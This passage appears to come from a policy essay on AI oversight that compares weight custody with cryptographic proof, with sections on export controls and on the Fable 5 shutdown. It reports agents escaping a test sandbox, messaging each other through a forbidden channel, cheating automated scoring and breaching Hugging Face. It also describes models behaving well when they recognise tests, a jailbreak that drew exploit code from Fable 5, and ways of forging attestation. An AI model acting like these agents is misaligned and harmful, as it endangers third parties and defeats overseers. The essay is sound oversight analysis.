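A test for rare behaviour can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The dangerous behaviour would then show up in an average of 0.1% of test tasks. In 300 tasks, the auditor would have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 95% if the model recognised none of them. A proof that the developer ran all 300 tasks honestly would not change this.

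Running the test in an enclave keeps the questions secret from the developer, but the model still receives them as input. Provable inference could also let an auditor check replies from real use. If the provider commits to its logs, the auditor can pick replies afterwards and confirm that the tested weights produced them. Nothing in the model's input could have indicated which replies the auditor would pick. But the auditor would need access to users' conversations, and the most dangerous requests may be too rare to appear in a sample.

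### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the company's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

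Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises METR's finding that many agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

Better evidence would have settled some questions about the incident. Outsiders know from OpenAI's report that the research model was responsible for most of the activity. If OpenAI had committed to its weights and logs at the time, it could have proved which model wrote which commands. Attestation could have shown which software was running and which safeguards were off.

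Commitments would also have made a later disclosure easier to trust. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release complete traces of the models' activity. OpenAI had not publicly agreed by the time of the article. With a Merkle root of the logs from July, OpenAI could release some records and prove that it hadn't altered them since, but it couldn't prove that the logs were complete.

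These tools would have done less to help Hugging Face identify the attacker, because an intruder doesn't attach a proof of inference to its commands. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face could have given the commands to AI developers and asked them to search their logs, but it would have relied on them to cooperate.

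No proof would have stopped the break-in. The weights were genuine, the test was authorised, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on purpose. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI had installed, so the software's hash would have matched the approved one.

Shivam reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such early warnings, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). A tamper-proof record of those events would have helped only if someone had read it and acted on it.

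Attestation might have helped indirectly. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. A regulator could require similar monitoring during internal tests and use attestation to check that it is running. The monitor would still have to detect the danger, and someone would have to respond in time.

Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the model does what the user asks. A programmer and a criminal may both ask it to find flaws in the same software. The proofs of the two answers would be equally valid, and neither would show what the user intended.

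### Small changes to an approved model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little computation. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a DNA sequence model whose developers had excluded a class of viruses from its training data for safety reasons. Fine-tuning for 0.72 hours on an H100 restored some of the missing ability, though it carried over poorly to more distantly related viruses. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that run took at most 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly four million times higher.

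Fine-tuning can also accidentally make a model less safe. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, severely weakened the safety of a Qwen2.5 model but had no obvious effect on a Llama 3 model. A proof that the developer used only Alpaca would be valid in both cases, so each fine-tuned model needs its own safety test.

The harm a small training run can do depends on the model it starts from. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one test and lower on the others, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open models. However, OpenAI was assessing its own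 model, and the same amount of fine-tuning could do more harm with a stronger one.

A regulator could base its rules on the starting model instead of the size of the training run, and require a provenance record that links each fine-tuned version to its parent. Honest companies could comply easily, but someone who fine-tunes a stolen or freely downloaded copy to commit a crime would not file a record.

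### Proving that dangerous knowledge was left out

Some claims about training data do bear directly on danger. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model can be kept ignorant of hazardous biology by removing the relevant texts before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. The filter has two stages:

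1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous.

The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. The two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

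The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text. Models protected by earlier methods, applied after training, withstood less than a tenth as much. For safety, the researchers used harmless questions and texts as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

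Other experiments suggest that filtering is easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters, using medicine as the stand-in. After filtering alone, an attacker needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to make the largest model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When the researchers also regularly adjusted the weights during training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, the attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many. These results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, who measured how well models answered questions rather than how well they predicted text. But a regulator couldn't assume that filtering resists 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in every field.

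A proof of filtering would have to show that the developer applied the agreed filter to all its raw data and trained only on what remained. The first part is feasible because an auditor with access to the data could repeat the filtering, which took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 H100s for their data.

Checking a random sample of documents would not be enough. If an auditor checked 3,000 and found no hazardous ones, up to 0.1% of the dataset could still be hazardous, at 95% confidence. In a dataset of 300 million documents, that could be as many as 300,000, about 12 times the 24,453 that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore hazardous knowledge.

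It is harder to show that the developer used no other data. Suppose it secretly added 3 billion tokens of hazardous text, ten times the amount in the fine-tuning attack. That is about 0.55% of 550 billion tokens and would fit into six of the 1,000 segments of a training transcript. An auditor who retrained 60 random segments would have only about a 31% chance of picking at least one of the six. Only a proof or replay of the whole run would reliably rule this out, and nobody can yet provide one for the largest models.

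If the developer could supply such a proof, it would be valuable because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. A model that recognises a test may withhold facts and reveal them later, but it can't do this with facts it never learned. The auditor would still have to test whether the filter had missed anything and whether the model could work out the missing facts.

Even a perfect filter would leave some harms possible. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might look it up. Some protections applied after training reduced this, but none withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing the information. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as writing abusive text, so it would probably not have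 stopped OpenAI's agents from trying to cheat.

### Reading a certificate as a promise of safety

People who see the word "verified" next to a model may assume that someone has found it safe. Companies have a commercial reason to encourage that assumption, and OPAQUE's chief executive has already overstated what TRACE records can prove.

The precision of cryptography makes it more tempting to confuse the reliability of a proof with the reliability of the test it certifies. Suppose a proof that a developer ran a safety test has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, but the test itself misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. A stronger proof would not lower that miss rate.

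Li and colleagues recommend that when developers publish a test's results, they also report how easily models recognise it as a test. A certificate could include this figure, along with the test's known error rate, the exact version of the weights, and the tools and safeguards in place during the test. It should also state that it doesn't cover fine-tuned copies or the same model with other tools. A hospital choosing a model could then see whether the test resembled the way its staff would use the model.

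## How does control over model weights compare as a means of oversight?

An auditor who finds that a model is dangerous can report the danger but can't turn the model off. Turning it off requires weight custody, which is control over who holds, runs and may alter the model's weights. Developers normally have custody of their own models, and governments have begun to claim a share of it.

Weights are easy to guard because they are compact. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may cost $100 million or more. The model's architecture and code are easier to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, explains that developers often publish them, and that others can reverse-engineer what isn't published, perhaps with much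 less effort than training new weights. So a developer that keeps the weights to itself withholds nearly everything another party would need to run the model.

### Hosting and restricted release

The most common form of custody is hosting, in which the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and users send prompts and get answers over the internet. Since every request passes through the developer's software, the developer can log it, block it or close the account it came from.

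Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, relies heavily on this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests and answers that could help with a cyberattack. When a classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them is still likely to get something harmless. As a result, programmers with legitimate questions get more refusals.

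A developer can also limit who may use a hosted model. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of companies in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give organizations time to strengthen their defences. The preview's successor, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few Glasswing partners.

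A few dozen known companies are much easier to watch than millions of anonymous users, and each could lose its contract. But an attacker who takes over one partner's account gets the model without most of its safeguards. Someone also has to choose which companies can use the model to look for flaws in their software first, and those left out may need the help just as much.

### Weights that unlock only on approved machines

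Some customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, such as a cloud that keeps data within their country's borders. Ordinary encryption, which RAND lists among its measures for protecting weights in storage and in transit, no longer protects them once the customer has the key.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, the company behind the TRACE records for AI agents, released a standard for this situation called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works:

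1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet to run them.
2. The program that wants to run the model asks a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key, for a challenge that works only once.
3. The customer's processor, and the GPU if the conditions require it, signs a report that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the program and a temporary encryption key.
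4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether the maker has revoked any of them, and whether the report is fresh.
5. If everything meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the temporary key, so that only the measured program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The temporary key prevents anyone from forwarding the decryption key to another machine. The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. Withdrawal presumably relies on the program having to request a key again, since a broker can't delete what is already on a machine.

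OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. But the demonstration in the public version runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public version's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a developer would have to test the actual machines separately.

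OPAQUE also admits that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key. A customer with one stolen key could therefore forge a report, obtain the decryption key for the weights on an unprotected machine, and copy them. The customer would then have a permanent copy of the model, whereas a forged report sent to a verifier is a single false claim that might later be discovered.

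Other protected formats try to hide or scramble the weights without special hardware. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticise recent secure release schemes for offering only informal security guarantees.

### Export control of weights

Governments can also control weights by law. The US export rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country, with exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also restricted advanced chips, because a buyer who can't get the weights may try to train a similar model.

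Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule left out models whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is understandable because licensing can't undo publication, but it created an odd incentive. A developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one Indian company but could have published them worldwide without it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, and says officials have been told not to enforce them.

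The formal repeal had not happened by mid-2026, when the law firm Miller & Chevalier found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The United States therefore still had a control on model weights in its regulations, but its officials had been told not to enforce it. Another firm, Pillsbury, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, decided that this instruction was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

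Even if fully enforced, the control would have missed most uses of these models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when a company offers a model over the internet, the weights stay on its servers. A foreign user can therefore use the model without importing the weights.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

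According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics about the danger. The legal provisions cited in the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, don't explain much either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but didn't say which of those uses the models made possible.

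Anthropic later said the immediate cause was that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government has confirmed only part of this account. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

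Both accounts concern what people could get the model to do. Neither mentions stolen weights, false records or an excessive training run, and no proof of provenance would have prevented the dispute.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all eight could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's prompts could repeat the comparison. If the result holds up, the order removed one model from the market but left the same ability freely available in others.

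On 26 June, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter that lifted the licence requirement for organizations on an attached list and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organizations regained access. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks on its own initiative. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

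### Does export law cover the use of a model?

The order's legality is doubtful. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This plainly covers a foreign employee who handles the weights, but the Harvard Law Review essay argues that it doesn't plainly cover a user, who sees neither the weights nor the code. The bureau has said that theoretical access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

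The government's best response relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough access lets a rival rebuild part of the model, giving access starts to resemble transferring the model. The essay replies that export law already has a similar case. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export.

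Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. The House of Representatives also seems to have seen a gap, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. At least one company sued over the order, but the controls ended a week later.

The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for oversight than the choice of statute. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licences, don't need sign-off from other departments. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties ask what evidence the department required, whether it had tested other models in the same way, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability. A developer that doesn't know the answers can't tell whether its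 next model is at risk.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed part of a standard that would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon report would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The AI Kill Switch Act is a broader proposal, which two congressmen introduced in July after the attack on Hugging Face (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

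### What custody can do that proof can't

The model was unavailable within hours of the order. A zero-knowledge proof can establish which weights produced a harmful answer, but it can't stop the model from producing another.

Custody of the weights also gave Anthropic other powers in the same case. It used classifiers to refuse requests. It monitored use and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It also fixed a weakness for all users at once by adding a classifier, without waiting for them to install an update. None of this works on a copy running on someone else's computer unless that computer enforces the rules itself.

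Control over the weights also lets an overseer act before anyone agrees on the facts. A cryptographic proof needs an exact claim, such as "these weights gave this answer". The government had no such claim about Fable 5 and still got what it wanted. This power is useful in an emergency, but routine use is dangerous because an overseer who can act without evidence can also act on a grudge. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order during a separate legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

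### How custody fails

A thief who copies the weights gets all the access that custody was meant to prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels according to the attacker a developer can withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At the time, RAND thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

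Developers disclose little about which security level they have reached. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a security standard for its more capable models that aims to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That aim is close to level 3, though outsiders haven't necessarily tested whether Anthropic achieves it. The Hugging Face incident doesn't suggest that the industry has moved far beyond level 3, since OpenAI failed to contain even its own agents. A foreign intelligence service would probably have left fewer warning signs than those agents did.

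One defence against theft relies on weights being much larger than answers. Suppose a developer limits all traffic leaving its servers to one megabyte per second. A token is about four bytes, so the service can still send around 250,000 tokens per second. A thief would need more than 11 days to extract a terabyte of weights, even using the entire connection. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve that time. A large service would need a higher limit, but the ratio of weights to answers would still favour the defender. The limit does not stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building.

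A developer that openly releases a model's weights deliberately gives up control over them, and nobody can reverse that. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. They can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

Controlling a model's weights doesn't stop others from copying its abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. A developer can limit each customer's queries and look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but it can't keep useful answers from also being useful for training, so the problem grows with the number of customers.

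Even perfect security for model weights wouldn't keep others from training a comparable model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the lag were the same for dangerous abilities, withholding a model would give everyone else about four months to prepare before they could expect a comparable open model. The lag may differ for a particular ability, and a developer may withhold the one in which it has a longer lead. Still, four months is a sensible default for planning. That is enough time to repair serious flaws in widely used software, but far too little to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

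Control over one company's weights therefore gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time. Project Glasswing makes sense when judged this way. A permanent ban on a single model would make less sense, because its competitors would catch up.

### Who watches the holder?

The strongest objection to custody is that it concentrates power. If only three or four companies are allowed to run the most capable models, their executives decide who can use them, on what terms, and what the companies do with them internally. OpenAI had complete custody of the models that attacked Hugging Face. This protected the weights from outsiders but did not keep OpenAI's mistakes from harming others.

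Government involvement doesn't automatically improve oversight. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though no law required such approval (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", which suggests they may feel pressure to take part in the voluntary testing framework of June 2026.

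Defenders of custody can reply that it needn't belong to a single party. Cryptographers can split a key so that several holders have to cooperate to use it. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone picks a random number, say 4, and computes 7 + 4t for t = 1, 2 and 3. The developer gets 11, a regulator gets 15 and an independent body gets 19. Any two of them can recover the key. The developer and the regulator, for example, see that the value rises by 4 at each step and go back one step from 11 to get 7. One share alone reveals nothing, because every possible key fits it. (Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.)

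A key broker could work this way, so that neither the developer nor a government could release the weights to a new site on its own. But the developer would still have an unencrypted copy from training the model. Shared control would bind the developer only if its own data centers also ran nothing but locked weights, and today's hardware can't enforce that against an owner who attacks it.

The other remedy is to publish the weights. Much of the research on proofs, including the tests of training transcripts and of FlashProve, depended on weights that companies and institutes had published. Anyone with suitable hardware can use public weights to re-run an answer, look for signs that a model recognises tests, or repeat a safety evaluation that the developer would rather not draw attention to. They would need the holder's permission to do any of this if the weights were closed.

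Scrutiny doesn't require that everyone have a model's weights, however. A regulator could require developers to give qualified researchers access in a secure facility. Current arrangements fall well short of that. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see the models' architecture, and OpenAI chose which organizations to admit. Publishing the weights also has a weakness as oversight, because researchers who find a fault can only warn people about it. For a model that adds little to what others already offer, the benefits of openness probably outweigh this weakness. For a model with a new and dangerous ability, it seems better to require inspection before publication, because publication can't be undone.

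### Custody and proof compared

| | Custody | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Who can run or change the model | What others can know about a computation |
| What the overseer learns | Nothing, unless the holder shares logs or gives access | Whether a specific claim is true |
| Can it stop anything? | Yes, as long as no copies exist elsewhere | No, though a rule can make permission depend on it |
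| What is left after a leak? | Nothing for the leaked copy | Old proofs stay valid, and a found copy can be matched to its source if nobody has altered it |
| Whom must one trust? | The holder, its staff and whoever can give it orders | Depends on the method, from the signer of a record to the mathematics and software of a proof |
| Readiness | Hosting is routine. Locked weights are at the preview stage. Legal powers exist but courts haven't settled their reach | Signatures and re-running are usable now. Proofs of single answers work for short texts. Proofs of large training runs don't exist |

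Most of the useful oversight arrangements need both control over model weights and cryptographic verification, though the two can look like rivals because a closed model needs proofs that an open one doesn't. Four cases show where both are needed.

### Four cases

Sharif's proposed internet standard for signing models and their outputs lists several threats, including companies that substitute weaker models without telling their customers. Custody of the weights makes this possible because only the host can see which weights are running. Signed logs with random re-runs would detect the swap, as would proofs of inference if the service ran an integer copy of the model.

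A proof that covered only the model weights might be equally valid for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, although only Fable 5 has strong safeguards. Requests that Fable 5 blocks also go to Opus 4.8, a substitution that Anthropic announces. A useful claim about Fable 5 would therefore have to name its underlying model, Opus 4.8, the classifiers and the rule for switching between the models. Attestation could cover all of this if the classifiers ran inside the measured software. An auditor who re-runs answers would also need access to the weights, which only their holder can grant.

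Custody of existing models hardly helps against an undeclared training run, because the weights to be guarded don't exist yet. It helps only if the run starts from a model that its developer has kept closed or locked, in which case a lock could prevent the weights from loading into a training program. A proof also helps only if it comes with coverage, which nobody can yet provide for a large data center. The practical control is over chips, which the 2025 US rule also covered.

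Custody is the only protection against the theft of model weights, though it increasingly relies on proof. A key broker releases weights based on an attestation, and the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed to hash all traffic at the edge of a data center could help investigators establish what left it. Once weights are stolen, the custodian no longer controls the copy and the thief has no reason to prove anything to anyone, so an overseer has to look for it.

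If investigators find a stolen copy of a model's weights, they can hash the file and compare the result with the developer's commitment. A match would establish which checkpoint leaked and might narrow down when. If the thief has altered the file, its hash won't match, and the developer would have to compare the weights directly or let investigators do so. A match by either method might support a prosecution or a diplomatic protest, but it wouldn't get the model back.

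**A developer's own internal use** is the hardest case for custody, because the party with custody is the one that needs watching. The June order applied within Anthropic only to foreign employees, so their colleagues who were citizens could have kept using the model. An order to shut down a model internally is legally possible, and the AI Kill Switch Act might provide for one, but an outsider could not tell whether the developer had obeyed.

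Proof can let outsiders see some of what happens inside a developer if the developer cryptographically commits to its internal checkpoints and logs, embedded evaluators re-run a sample, and someone checks that the records are complete. In OpenAI's case, an outsider with such records could have read the agents' notes to each other before the attack. The outsider could then have warned OpenAI, the government or the public, but only OpenAI, or someone able to give it orders, could have stopped the agents.
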